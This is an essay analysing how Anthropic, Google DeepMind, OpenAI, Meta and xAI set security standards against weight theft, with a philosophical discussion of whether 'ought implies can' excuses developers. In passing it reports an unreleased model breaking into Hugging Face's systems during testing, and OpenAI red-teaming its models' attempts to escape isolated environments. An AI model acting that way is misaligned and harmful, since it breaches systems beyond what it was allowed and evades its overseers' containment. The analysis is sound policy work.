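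Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively, but became more favorable as they studied the policy. They compare three choices. Anthropic could pause as promised and fall behind. It could keep the promise but use its exit when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that it was adding little risk even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they prefer because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment that a company won't follow. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause.

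But they worry that other companies may cite Anthropic when weakening their own policies, without adopting its new reports, and that Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own progress. They argue that if Anthropic believes only collective action can solve the problem, it should be pushing harder for regulation. They also think it could have made more commitments of its own, such as a minimum of staff or money for its safety goals. That suggestion is a useful answer to the claim of impossibility, because a company can commit to spending a set amount on keeping states out even if it can't promise to succeed.

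### What the higher levels reveal about ASL-3

In 2026, Anthropic explained why it would not commit to protection above ASL-3. It reported no difficulty in principle with the standard it had adopted, so these statements do not explain why ASL-3 excluded state attackers in 2024. Using them as evidence about the earlier decision requires assuming that the same doubts already influenced it.

Anthropic gives some support to that assumption. In its 2026 announcement, Anthropic said it had recognized when writing its original policy that some countermeasures at later thresholds would probably be difficult or impossible for one company. Its example was preventing states from misusing models, which is different from preventing theft. When Anthropic sketched ASL-4 security in 2023, it mentioned new research and years of planning, but no need for government help. If its recollection is accurate and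 extends to theft, Anthropic's doubts about its ability to stop states predated its decision to exclude them from ASL-3, but did not keep it from planning protection against states for AI research in 2024.

The industry recommendations are better evidence that feasibility was not the only reason for leaving states out at ASL-3. Anthropic wrote them to describe what safety would require, regardless of what it could promise alone. If feasibility had been the only reason, one would expect states to reappear in the recommendation for models that help novices make non-novel weapons. Instead, Anthropic asks for an argument about individuals and fairly small teams, and the only theft it mentions taking precautions against is opportunistic. A strict reading could also cover states, because a state might steal the weights and pass them to a small team, but Anthropic lists no measures against that.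 Anthropic was willing to recommend difficult measures, since it asks for security near SL4 in the next row, where the model could help stronger attackers.

This is the closest thing in Anthropic's policies to a test of what it would do if protection became easier, and the limit at ASL-3 did not change. The test is imperfect because Anthropic wrote the recommendations 16 months after it excluded states and may have copied its existing standard without reconsidering the question. Even so, the recommendations fit the risk-based reason Anthropic gave in 2024 better than a hidden reason based on feasibility.

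Anthropic takes a different position on models that can help make novel weapons. It declines to promise the protection it recommends for them, citing what one company can achieve and what its competitors would do. If such a model is kept under ASL-3 security, state attackers are excluded from the standard because of feasibility and competition, even though the standard has the same name as in 2024.

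## Where other developers and regulators drew the line, and the reasons they gave

Like Anthropic, other developers have had to decide how dangerous a model must be before its weights need strong protection, and which thieves that protection should stop. Anthropic's reason for excluding states, that they would gain little, would look stronger if several other companies had independently excluded them for the same reason.

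Four of the other developers revised or supplemented their policies in 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. Meta replaced its earlier policy with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* the same month, and xAI's new framework (2026) took effect on June 30. OpenAI issued the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025 and began rewriting it in the summer of 2026.

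Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a code of practice for general-purpose AI. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a sample policy for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the code's safety and security chapter.

| | Biological ability that triggers weight security | Attackers or RAND level | Reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (ASL-3) | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Mainly non-state attackers; roughly SL3 | Risk: states would gain little |
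| Google DeepMind | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers | Risk: the actors who would gain most are weak hackers |
| OpenAI | Meaningful help to novices in making known biological or chemical threats | External and internal adversaries, with no level | None |
| Meta | Substantial contribution to any of several scenarios, from small unskilled groups to novel weapons | Internal and external attackers, with no level | None for High-risk models; feasibility and commercial cost for Critical ones |
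| xAI | No biological trigger | Non-state attackers, insiders and state-sponsored actors, with no level | None |
| EU code | No separate biological trigger; covers models with systemic risk | Apparently left to the developer | Apparently left to the developer |

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all require stronger security once a model helps people who are not experts, but only Anthropic and Google DeepMind explicitly say that this security is meant to stop non-state attackers.

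OpenAI comes close to arguing that states can be excluded on grounds of risk, but doesn't make the argument. It describes the danger from a model at its High threshold for biology as more frequent terrorism by non-state actors. Its security requirements for such a model include layered defences, strict limits on access and independent audits, but OpenAI doesn't say whether these should stop a state. Its staff must draw up threat models listing likely attackers and their methods, and any decision about states may be recorded there.

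xAI does name states, but it promises little about them. It will keep a documented "Security Goal" that lists the attackers its protections are designed for, among them state-sponsored actors. For the protections themselves it cites encryption, access controls, monitoring, a US government standard for sensitive but unclassified information, and an outside audit. RAND judged in 2024 that standard practice would not keep a determined state out of a system connected to the internet.

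In an earlier framework, xAI claimed its security was enough to prevent theft by "a motivated non-state actor". The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* said this claim was not credible and pointed out that xAI had not justified it. xAI has since added states to its list of attackers and dropped the claim that its security is sufficient. A company that lists many attackers commits to very little if it doesn't also say how likely its defences are to stop them. Anthropic's list is shorter, but Anthropic commits to being "highly protected" against everyone on it.

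The EU code seems to give developers a good deal of freedom in how they describe attackers. xAI and OpenAI both follow its safety and security chapter, but their descriptions differ considerably. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public summary under the code, discusses insiders but names no class of outside attacker. It uses "risk-based approach" to mean a way of allocating security resources. OpenAI's full document under the code may be more specific.

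The EU may have considered a firmer rule. In what appears to be an older edition of its *Safety and Security Framework*, based on the code's third draft, METR asked for protection that met at least the goals of SL3. If the draft itself required this, the regulators' minimum was close to Anthropic's line, although developers would still have been free to plan for state attackers.

### Google DeepMind sets a lower level

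Google DeepMind gives a separate reason for each of its security levels, so its policy is unusually useful for separating risk from feasibility. For models that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, it first argues for strong security because defences against some of these weapons are hard to build, so a theft could do great damage. It then argues that the people who would gain most from the model are "unlikely to pose a substantial exfiltration threat" at the level of RAND's third class of attackers, which SL3 is meant to defend against.

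Anthropic argued that the best hackers would gain little from the model, while Google DeepMind argues that the attackers who would gain most lack the skill to steal it. Both companies assume that few attackers are good at stealing weights and also badly need the information the model could provide.

Both arguments are therefore weaker if a thief might pass the weights on. This is a bigger problem for Google DeepMind's argument, because its lower security level leaves more thieves who might succeed. As an invented example, suppose a group with few resources has a 1% chance of stealing the weights itself. A criminal gang has a 20% chance and, if it succeeded, a 5% chance of selling them to that group. The group is then as likely to get the weights from the gang as to steal them. This example shows why the eventual user's hacking skill is a poor guide to how much security a model needs.

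Google DeepMind partly makes up for this by adding measures to SL2, which may include background checks, teams that look for insider threats, and exercises in which testers imitate well-resourced attackers. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, describes the addition as a welcome higher bar for misuse risks. But the added measures are somewhat at odds with the stated reason, because a company that expects only weak hackers to want its model has less need to prepare for well-resourced ones.

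Google DeepMind's recommended level is still lower than Anthropic's for a similar biological ability. At its own level 3, which is for models that have substantially accelerated AI research, Google DeepMind suggests measures to stop any one person from accessing the weights alone and to prevent data from leaving. Anthropic already uses both kinds of control under ASL-3. The gap may be smaller in practice, since Google DeepMind says its security may commonly exceed the levels it recommends.

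Inability to do better probably doesn't explain the lower level. Google DeepMind recommends level 3 for models that accelerate AI research and level 4 for models that could fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams. If it thought SL2 with additions was the most a developer could manage, it would have no reason to recommend more for other models. It may be recommending levels it doesn't yet know how to reach, and models may not have been close to either threshold when it wrote them. Even so, the levels rise with the danger, as they did in Anthropic's 2024 policy.

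Cost is a more plausible rival explanation, and Google DeepMind discusses it openly. It accepts that well-resourced states might be interested in models that greatly assist cyberattacks. It still recommends the same security level for them as for biology, because society can adapt and automate its defences, so higher levels "and the resulting costs to innovation" are probably not warranted. It applies similar cost-benefit reasoning to models that can manipulate people on a large scale.

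Of Google DeepMind's three misuse explanations, only the one for biological and other mass-casualty weapons does not mention innovation. That is a reason to take it at face value, because a company trying to hide its concern about innovation would be unlikely to state it in the next two tables. But Google DeepMind also says that all its protections should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation", so the same concern may have had some influence on its position on biological weapons too.

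At level 4, the first level on RAND's scale to cover leading state-backed groups, Google DeepMind adds that the whole frontier AI field must adopt the requirement. It makes a weaker claim about every level, that its recommendations will do little good unless everyone follows them. It may also accept less security for a model if the protection matches what other developers give similar models. The level therefore depends on what competitors do, as well as on risk and cost.

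### Meta names feasibility

Meta sorts models into three classes of risk. A model is High risk if deploying it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, for example by enabling a small group with little skill to carry out complex biological work. For these models, Meta promises tighter access to the weights and security "to prevent their tampering or exfiltration". It doesn't specify which attackers it has in mind. Read literally, the promise is to stop all of them, including states. No developer could guarantee that, so the promise is better understood as an aim.

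Meta calls a model Critical if it could contribute to a catastrophe during development, or if deploying it would uniquely enable one and Meta can't reduce the risk. Meta promises to prevent theft of these models "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". The promise is therefore limited both by what anyone can do and by what a company can afford. Meta gives no figure for the cost at which protection would stop being practicable.

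Meta attaches this qualification to its promise only for Critical models, not for the less dangerous High-risk ones. A purely risk-based policy would do the reverse. This matters particularly for weight security because Meta's description of the Critical class for chemical and biological risks includes theft of the weights before full deployment as a possible route to disaster.

Meta says it will continue developing a Critical model only after safeguards have reduced the risk to the level of its lowest class. It doesn't treat whatever protection is practicable as sufficient. It also says the access restrictions needed to guard such a model are "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because development requires many people to work with the model.

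Meta offers no measurements to support its view of what is feasible, and Anthropic's prototypes of isolated research environments may eventually show that this view is too pessimistic. Meta also judges for itself when the risk has fallen enough. Still, it openly admits the limits of what is feasible and accepts a duty to stop, whereas Anthropic's 2026 policy usually lets the company proceed when a protection is unachievable, as long as it publishes its risk assessment.

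Meta's wording shows that a large developer can put "commercially practicable" into a safety policy. A company that wanted to limit its duties because of cost therefore did not have to invent a finding about risk, although it might have preferred one to protect its reputation. The wording is little evidence of why Anthropic left out states in 2024, since Meta never distinguished between state and non-state thieves.

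### OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's policy is the most likely to change. During testing in July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) connected that incident with early evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's thresholds.

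The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* observed that the existing version did not specify how OpenAI would protect a Critical model. OpenAI's rule was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls for that level. The same rule applies to biology, where a model is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if it can make a regulated or novel threat without human intervention when connected to the right equipment.

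This gives OpenAI a stricter written rule than Anthropic now has for help with novel weapons. But the rule is about writing a standard, and OpenAI can choose how demanding to make it. By August, when Astra had made the question urgent, OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned run of another kind on hold. According to Axios, many other projects involving Astra or cyber research would stay paused until they met a tougher security standard. If OpenAI specifies in its rewritten framework which attackers that standard should stop, and explains why, that will be the first clear sign of where it draws the line.

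In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now thinks developers should train frontier models without live internet access. It runs its own models in restricted environments on clusters cut off entirely from the internet, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It says the new requirements slow its releases.

OpenAI built these barriers to contain its models, but they should also make the weights harder to steal. This matters to the feasibility argument because Anthropic had doubted in May that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. OpenAI restructured its research systems within about four months of an incident that had made the danger hard to ignore.

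The comparison is loose because Anthropic was discussing protection against theft, which requires a company to restrict its own staff and suppliers as well as its models. OpenAI also has to keep the weights of its released models on computers that answer customers' requests. Its new barriers therefore don't amount to SL4. But they suggest that at least some of the measures developers called impractical were feasible but burdensome, and that developers had not yet found a strong enough reason to adopt them.

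### What agreement would show

If every developer had left out state attackers, they might all have analysed the risk correctly or run into the same practical limit, or the others might have copied Anthropic. How much their agreement proves would depend on which of these happened.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company judging independently excludes state attackers 80% of the time if states would gain little, and 40% of the time if they would gain a lot. An observer who starts out 50% confident that states would gain little should become 67% confident after seeing one such company exclude them. A second company that judged independently and also excluded them should raise the observer's confidence to 80%. If the second company copied the first, confidence should stay at 67%. If both companies would have excluded states anyway because they couldn't stop them, it should stay at 50%.

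Only two companies drew the line explicitly, so their agreement would be modest evidence even if they had decided independently, and they were not very independent. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces frontier AI safety policies to an idea that METR introduced in 2023, and counts twelve developers that had published one. Google DeepMind refers readers to METR's comparison and to the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, and it defines its security levels by RAND's scale, which Anthropic also consulted.

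OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's earlier framework influenced its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. It also allows itself to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, provided it says so publicly. Anthropic had adopted a similar exception six months earlier, but OpenAI added a condition that its own safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's.

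But the companies did not copy everything. They measure a model's help with weapons against different baselines. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, in its 2025 threshold, with the online resources of 2023. Google DeepMind also set a lower security level and gave a different reason for it. A company that was only imitating Anthropic would probably have copied both the level and the reason.

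Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind explains why a capable thief would keep the weights to itself. This shared gap is some evidence of a common source, since shared mistakes suggest copying more than shared correct answers do. The evidence is not strong, because anyone who treats who can steal a model and who would benefit from it as separate questions is likely to overlook the same thing.

A shared limit on what developers can do is the weakest explanation for these differences. Google DeepMind recommends more security for AI research than for biology, and so did Anthropic in 2024, although each company has to guard both kinds of model. For models that help novices, both companies set security below the strongest level they described, and Google DeepMind set it below what Anthropic had already put in place. These choices fit a judgment about risk, or about whether the extra security was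 worthwhile, better than an inability to do more.

The ceiling is a better explanation at higher security levels. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both recommend roughly SL4 for models that could automate the work of large research teams, and both present it as a task for the whole field. Anthropic put its ASL-3 protections in place on its own, though, for models that help novices. Google DeepMind doubts that any of its levels will do much good unless the whole field applies them, but it repeats that condition in the recommendation itself only at level 4. Both companies therefore stress field-wide action most for the protection that would have to stop states.

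## The defence that nobody is obliged to do the impossible

When developers say that stopping a state is a job for the whole field, they are usually doing more than describing an engineering problem. They also imply that a company does nothing wrong if it leaves the job undone. Set out as an argument, the defence is short:

1. A developer ought to stop an attacker only if it can.
2. No developer can now stop a determined state.
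3. So a developer that leaves determined states out of its security standard breaks no duty.

Nobody at the AI companies seems to have made this argument explicitly, so it is reconstructed here from what people have said about realism and collective action. Anthropic described its 2026 commitments as "difficult but still achievable", in contrast to its older commitments for more capable models. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky called the goals attached to CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 "not close to achievable" and the requirements "unreasonable on the merits". Neither Anthropic nor Karnofsky wrote that the company therefore had no duty to meet them, but a reader could easily draw that conclusion.

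### Ought implies can

The argument starts from the principle that "ought implies can", which people usually trace to Immanuel Kant. He wrote that "duty commands nothing but what we can do". Stern (2004), in *Does ‘Ought’ Imply ‘Can’?*, examines the relevant passages and finds that Kant mostly reasons from duty to ability. Kant infers that people must be able to become better from the fact that the moral law commands it.

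Those who defend developers argue in the other direction, that developers have no duty to do what they cannot do. This is logically the same principle, and Kant himself cited a Latin maxim that nobody is obliged beyond what he can do. But he also warned against working out people's duties from what experience shows they can do. That warning applies better to willpower than to engineering, because a sense of duty does not make anyone able to build a secure chip.

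Vranas (2007), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, states the principle precisely. Someone has an obligation at a given time only if, at that time, they have both the ability and the opportunity to fulfil it. Ability means having the skills, physical capacities and knowledge. Opportunity means being in a situation where one can use them, so a strong chess player has no opportunity to beat somebody who refuses to play.

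Vranas's argument has three steps. Anyone with an obligation to do something has a reason to do it. A reason for action is always a reason for something the person could potentially do. And people can potentially do only what they have the ability and opportunity to do. Someone who can't lift a truck with their bare hands therefore has no reason to lift it, and so no obligation to. Vranas admits that the middle step may be more controversial than the principle that nobody is obliged to do the impossible.

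His definition of "can" is broad. A woman can reach into a cesspool for her wallet even if she can't bring herself to do it, and people can do things that would kill them. She can also beat a chess opponent who usually beats her, because someone can be able to do something without being likely to succeed. By this definition, a developer can keep a state out if it has the knowledge and equipment and would sometimes succeed, even if doing so would ruin it. Saying that no developer can do so is therefore a very strong claim, and RAND's description of SL4 as costly and inconvenient doesn't support it.

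Some philosophers reject the principle altogether. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued in 1984 that "ought" only suggests "can" in conversation, much as "some of the guests have left" suggests that others are still there. People seldom tell others to do things they can't do, so listeners assume they can. But an "ought" statement may be true even when that assumption is wrong. On this view, a bank can truthfully tell a bankrupt customer that he ought to repay his loan today.

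This is a minority position. Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016), including Sinnott-Armstrong himself, name Kant, Sidgwick, Moore and Parfit among those who accept the principle, and call its opponents "a few contrarians". Streumer (2003), in *Does ‘Ought’ Conversationally Implicate ‘Can’?*, answers Sinnott-Armstrong by restating the principle with attention to tense. Another reply, *‘Ought Implies Can’*, argues that "can" doesn't reliably pass either of the usual tests for a conversational suggestion. The tests are whether listeners could work the suggestion out from what the speaker said and whether the speaker could cancel it.

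A developer may not need to win this dispute. Stern thinks the best argument for the principle is that it is wrong to blame people for what they can't control. He accepts that argument but points out that judging a person is different from judging what they did, so someone may be blameless even though what they did was wrong. The argument therefore supports only "blame implies can", and Sinnott-Armstrong's objection does not apply to that weaker principle. The weaker principle is enough to excuse a developer that could not protect its weights, but it doesn't make leaving them unprotected acceptable.

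### Unable or unwilling

Much of the evidence that developers can't stop states shows only that they are unwilling to do what that would take. In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (2011), the philosopher David Estlund points out that if people will not meet a standard, this might count against their behaviour rather than against the standard. Karnofsky predicted in February 2026 that no leading AI company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. Even if he is right about what companies will choose, that doesn't show they are unable to do otherwise.

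In *Reply to Wiens*, Estlund (2015) defends the bolder claim that justice may require things people can't bring themselves to do, such as voting against their own interests or paying employees more than self-interest would justify. An employer who finds such a wage unthinkable is still able to pay it. By the same reasoning, a board is able to accept two years without a new model even if it can't bring itself to do so.

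The defence is slightly stronger for companies than for people, because a company might be unable to carry out the plan even if its leaders were willing. A chief executive who orders a long pause may lose the board's support, the best engineers may leave, and investors may refuse to pay for security work at a company with nothing new to sell. But the company could still stop training dangerous models, if necessary by going out of business. People still dispute whether anybody could reasonably ask this of it.

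Some philosophers use a less demanding test. Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, read the "can" in "ought implies can" as "feasible", so people are obliged to do only what is feasible for them. Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith treat feasibility as partly a matter of degree. Hard constraints, such as the laws of physics, rule an outcome out, while soft ones, such as cost, institutions and habits, only make it less feasible. Most of the constraints that keep a developer from reaching SL4 are soft.

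The looser reading lets a developer plead great difficulty as well as strict impossibility, but the developer then has to explain how much difficulty is enough to excuse it. That depends on what is at stake. Most people would excuse a father who wouldn't swim a cold river to fetch a hat, but not one who wouldn't swim it to save his child. A developer that pleads difficulty therefore has to estimate the danger from states, which the defence seemed to make unnecessary.

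Being unable to stop an attacker doesn't cancel a duty to hinder it. A debtor who can't repay a whole loan can often repay half, and a developer that can't make theft by a state unlikely can often make it less likely. ASL-3 controls hinder states to some extent, but a standard that excludes targeted state attacks requires no further protection against them.

### Secure the model or do not build it

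A critic can grant both premises and still reject the conclusion by arguing that the duty is to secure the model against states or not build it, rather than simply to secure it, as the defence assumes. A developer that can't secure the model can still choose not to build it, so it can always meet this duty, and "ought implies can" gives it no excuse.

With ordinary duties, being unable to do something safely is often a reason not to do it. Nobody thinks that a man whose eyesight is too poor to drive safely at night is therefore entitled to drive unsafely. Similarly, a laboratory that can't contain a virus may not keep it.

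Anthropic's earlier policies had the same form, since they required it to pause if it couldn't provide a required protection. Karnofsky also accepts that a pause is possible. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter said that keeping the weights off internet-connected computers would require a company to shut down its consumer product and lose 99% of its income. The figure is offhand, but a company could do this, even though it would hate to.

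The duty to "secure it or do not build it" can't apply to everything a thief might misuse. Car makers can't stop determined thieves, and some stolen cars kill people, but hardly anyone concludes that car makers should close. The duty is plausible only when the harm would be very great and the theft would add substantially to its likelihood. If a state would gain almost nothing from a model that explains standard virology to novices, the developer has no duty to hold the model back because a state might steal it. The duty is more plausible for a model like Mythos 5, which Anthropic thought could significantly help well-resourced attackers when its safeguards were off.

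### What one developer's restraint achieves

A developer can admit that it could stop building and still deny that stopping would help. The duty is meant to keep dangerous people from getting a dangerous model. If several companies have equally useful models, a state that can't steal one company's model can try to steal another's.

Suppose three developers have such models, a state tries to steal from each, and its chances of success at each are independent of one another. These figures are invented.

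| Chance of theft from each developer | Chance that the state gets at least one model, from three developers | The same chance if one developer stops |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 19% |
| 30% | 66% | 51% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 99% |

When each attempted theft has a 30% chance of success, one developer stopping cuts the overall chance that a theft succeeds by about 15 percentage points. At 90%, it makes almost no difference. So if the defence is right that developers can hardly keep states out, one developer achieves less by stopping alone. But where only one company has a model this capable, stopping removes the danger until somebody else catches up.

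Stopping might even make things worse. Karnofsky expects that a pause by Anthropic would motivate its rivals and help them raise money and recruit. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would welcome the chance to overtake them, so he considers the common comparison of the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma too optimistic. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by pressing on. He also argues that the leader in a race can most credibly offer a draw, so a careful company that wants a general slowdown has a reason to stay in front.

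This argument may be correct, but it depends on predictions that outsiders can hardly check, about how soon rivals would catch up and how well those rivals guard their weights. Karnofsky himself believes a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances. He has written a private document about them, but he isn't confident enough in any description of those circumstances to commit to it. OpenAI's partial pauses in August 2026 show that a leading company will sometimes hold back alone, but they followed an embarrassing incident and are poor evidence about a pause of several years.

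Every developer can also make this argument at the same time. If three companies each reason that the other two will go ahead anyway, each may be right about the others, and the state ends up with three targets. Someone who judges actions only by their results may have to accept that each company was justified. Others think that a duty not to put people in grave danger still applies when somebody else will do it anyway, just as a doctor may refuse to sell opioid prescriptions while knowing that the buyer will find another doctor.

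Whoever is right, the developer has moved from arguing that it can't do its duty to arguing that restraint would mean giving up a lot and achieving little. To show this, it has to compare the danger with and without its own model.

### Standards that nobody can meet

Another reply concerns what a company should write into its policy. The philosopher James Griffin, whose view Stern criticises, argued that a standard too far from human abilities loses its point. Health is a sensible aim for medicine because doctors can do something to bring it about. He thought that being perfect may be so far beyond people that a command to be perfect is not a moral standard at all.

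Karnofsky's description of preparing for ASL-4 fits Griffin's worry. The company seemed to have to choose between "Hail Marys", which would probably waste a lot of effort, and ordinary improvements made in the hope that the requirement wouldn't apply soon. Meanwhile, the people assessing the models were under pressure to find that the models fell below the thresholds.

An unachievable promise can mislead outsiders too. A commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled conversations with people who thought it vital to stay ahead of China in AI. When the commenter objected that China would just steal the weights, the others replied that Anthropic had committed to preventing this. These are one person's memories of private conversations, but people plausibly relied on the commitment when making plans.

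Stern has two answers to Griffin. The first is that an ideal nobody can reach may still inspire people, and he quotes the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, who doubted that anyone could wholeheartedly love a mediocre moral standard. The second is that a standard could be correct even if stating it served no purpose. Anthropic's experience gives the first answer only limited support, because Karnofsky found the ASL-4 goals more daunting than inspiring. The second answer is sound, but a company's policy needs to be useful as well as correct.

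The rule "secure it or do not build it" does give guidance, because a company that can't secure a model can comply by stopping. People are tempted to cheat because complying is so expensive. A company can reduce that temptation without dropping the requirement by letting somebody with less to lose judge whether it can secure the model.

Anthropic has taken a step in that direction. Its 2026 policy requires outside experts to review its Risk Reports in certain circumstances, with access to all or nearly all of the text, though this requirement did not yet apply to its models in February 2026. Karnofsky explains that it applies only to very capable models because the company has almost no experience with such reviews and independent reviewers are hard to find. Even a nonprofit may have a conflict of interest, since Anthropic's employees could be among its major donors.

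### An inability of the developer's own making

Vranas begins his paper with a student who has gone to the movies instead of writing an essay due at nine o'clock. At 8:57 the student admits to being unable to hand it in on time, and argues that there is therefore no obligation to do so. The professor objects that people could then escape their duties by making themselves unable to fulfil them.

Vranas agrees with the student about the obligation but thinks the student still deserves to fail. He gives the example of a man who is due to marry in Boston at 9 a.m. and boards a plane to Seattle at 8:30. Once the plane has left, the man is no longer obliged to be at the wedding by nine. But at 8:30 he was still obliged not to do anything that would make him miss it, and he broke that obligation by boarding. He is to blame for this and for its bad consequences, and he has new obligations, starting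 with an apology.

To show that the old obligation lapses, Vranas imagines someone who has promised to return a friend's rare book by nine but has lost it abroad. At 8:30 he can buy the only other copy, which would suit the friend just as well. He clearly ought to buy it and hand it over. He is not obliged to hand over both copies, so the obligation to return the first must already have ended.

Suppose a developer begins training a dangerous model in January for release in December, knowing that it needs 18 months to move the weights onto an isolated network. In December, it can truthfully say that it is unable to have the network ready, and Vranas would agree that it has no obligation to do so by then. But if the danger was great enough, it had an obligation in January not to start training a model it would be unable to guard. By December it has new duties, such as delaying the release or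 restricting who can use the model. Philosophers who reject Vranas's view would say that the original duty persists as well, so neither view excuses the developer.

Whether this describes Anthropic depends on the year. The company had early notice, since it wrote in 2023 that ASL-4 security might take several years of planning, and RAND published its lists of measures in 2024. If Anthropic sincerely believed that states would gain little from stealing the models of 2025, it had no strong duty to hurry to protect those models from them. By June 2026, it could no longer say with the same confidence that states would gain little, and it had known about the long lead times for almost three years.

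Anthropic also had other security work to do in those years. Karnofsky worries that the old policy drew too much attention to a few measures for protecting weights, especially the limits on outgoing data, and too little to many small weaknesses that matter for other threats too. Vranas's principle is about obligations that other reasons can outweigh, so a developer that delayed protection against states to fix more common weaknesses may have chosen well. It has a much weaker excuse if it delayed that protection to release models sooner.

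Competition makes it harder to assign blame. Vranas distinguishes people who make themselves unable to fulfil an obligation from people like a debtor who is robbed ten minutes before the loan is due. A developer might say it is more like the debtor because its rivals set the pace and left it no time. But nobody forces a company to compete at the frontier, and Anthropic knew when it started that others were already competing.

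### What companies and governments can do together

Even if no single developer can stop a determined state, several developers and a government might be able to do so together. Similarly, four people can carry a piano upstairs when one can't. None of them has a duty to carry it alone, but each may have a duty to take a corner or to find the others.

RAND expected that reaching SL5 would probably require help from national security agencies, which implies it might be possible with their help. Anthropic says it hoped in 2023 that the dangers would be plain to everyone by the time models reached the higher thresholds, so that it could work with governments on safeguards too hard for one company. That hasn't happened, but Anthropic still calls effective government engagement on AI safety "both necessary and achievable".

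If Anthropic is right about that, the defence excuses it from solving the problem alone, but it still has a duty to help bring about a solution. Williams and Freund had this in mind when they argued that it should push harder for regulation. Some of the responsibility also passes to governments, which can't claim the same inability because they can provide much of what a company lacks, including the power to vet its staff and bind its rivals.

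A group of companies and governments is harder to hold to a duty than a single company is, because it has no management and makes no decisions as a group. Each member can wait for the others. The United States and China may not want the same outcome, since each might want its own spies to still be able to steal the other's models. So even if everybody together could protect the weights, there may be no one in particular who has failed to do so.

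Karnofsky writes that, in his experience, policymakers care a great deal about which safety practices are feasible without slowing the industry much, and that it is far easier to pass a law requiring what developers already do than one requiring what nobody does yet. If each developer waits for regulation before trying to keep states out, regulators will see no developer doing it and will be reluctant to require it. A developer that moves first, even partway, therefore improves its own security and makes such a law easier to pass. Anthropic's mock research environment could help in this way if the company published what it learned about the loss of productivity.

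### Fault and danger

Suppose the defence succeeds completely because no developer can stop a determined state, nobody is at fault for that, restraint by one company would achieve nothing, and governments refuse to help. The developer is then blameless, but the danger is the same as if it had carelessly left the weights just as exposed.

A doctor who has run out of antivenom through no fault of her own isn't to blame if a patient dies of a snakebite. But her innocence gives a patient no reason to feel safe, and it would be wrong for her to tell him that the bite is harmless because she can't treat it, since he needs to know that he should try another hospital.

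The risk sum introduced earlier includes the chance of theft, but not whether the developer is at fault. The harder it is to keep states out, the higher that chance is. Stronger evidence that a developer can't stop a state is therefore more reason to worry about theft, unless the theft would add very little to the danger.

The defence can therefore support excluding state attackers only if the developer openly presents the exclusion as a practical limit. The developer could say that it doesn't promise to stop them because it can't, and then give its best estimate of the remaining danger. METR proposed something similar in 2023, in a passage that *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reproduces. METR said that a developer that keeps scaling because others are racing ahead should explicitly tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it is using an exception and that its scaling is no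 longer safe.

Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea, would now tone this language down. He thinks a company may spend a long time unable to show that the risk is low or to convince others that it is high. That is a fair objection to announcing an emergency on weak evidence, but a company can admit that it doesn't know how large a danger is without raising an alarm. Anthropic now promises that its Risk Reports will address any gaps between its own protections and those it recommends to the industry, and it hopes that publicizing them will lead to better policy. Its 2024 policy left out state attackers on the grounds that they would gain little, but Anthropic's inability to defend against them could not make that true.

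## The charge that a practical limit was presented as a risk finding

Some critics think Anthropic wrote its security standard around what it could already do and then described the gaps as harmless. The strongest version of their charge about states that the record supports is that Anthropic knew by October 2024 how hard it would be to stop states, and had a strong motive not to require anything it couldn't do, because missing a security requirement would have halted its work. It excluded targeted state attacks on the grounds that states would gain little, citing a test it had not yet run. In May 2025, days before it first had to meet the standard, it also excluded more of its own employees, again saying the risk was small. In June 2026 it reported that its newest model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but it continued to exclude states.

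If this is right, Anthropic presented a practical decision as a finding about danger, as Wagner accused regulators of doing. But this charge is pieced together from different critics, each of whom makes only part of it. Most make the milder claim that Anthropic weakened its promises. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt comes closest to making the full charge, but he was writing about employees, not states.

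### Critics who say that Anthropic weakened its promises

Readers had their first chance to object in October 2024, when Anthropic published the wording that excludes states. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reviewed the new policy as soon as it came out. A list in the discussion below the post classed the threshold for AI research and the ASL-3 rules against misuse as weaker than before. It classed the ASL-3 Security Standard as not weaker, though it described both versions as "quite vague".

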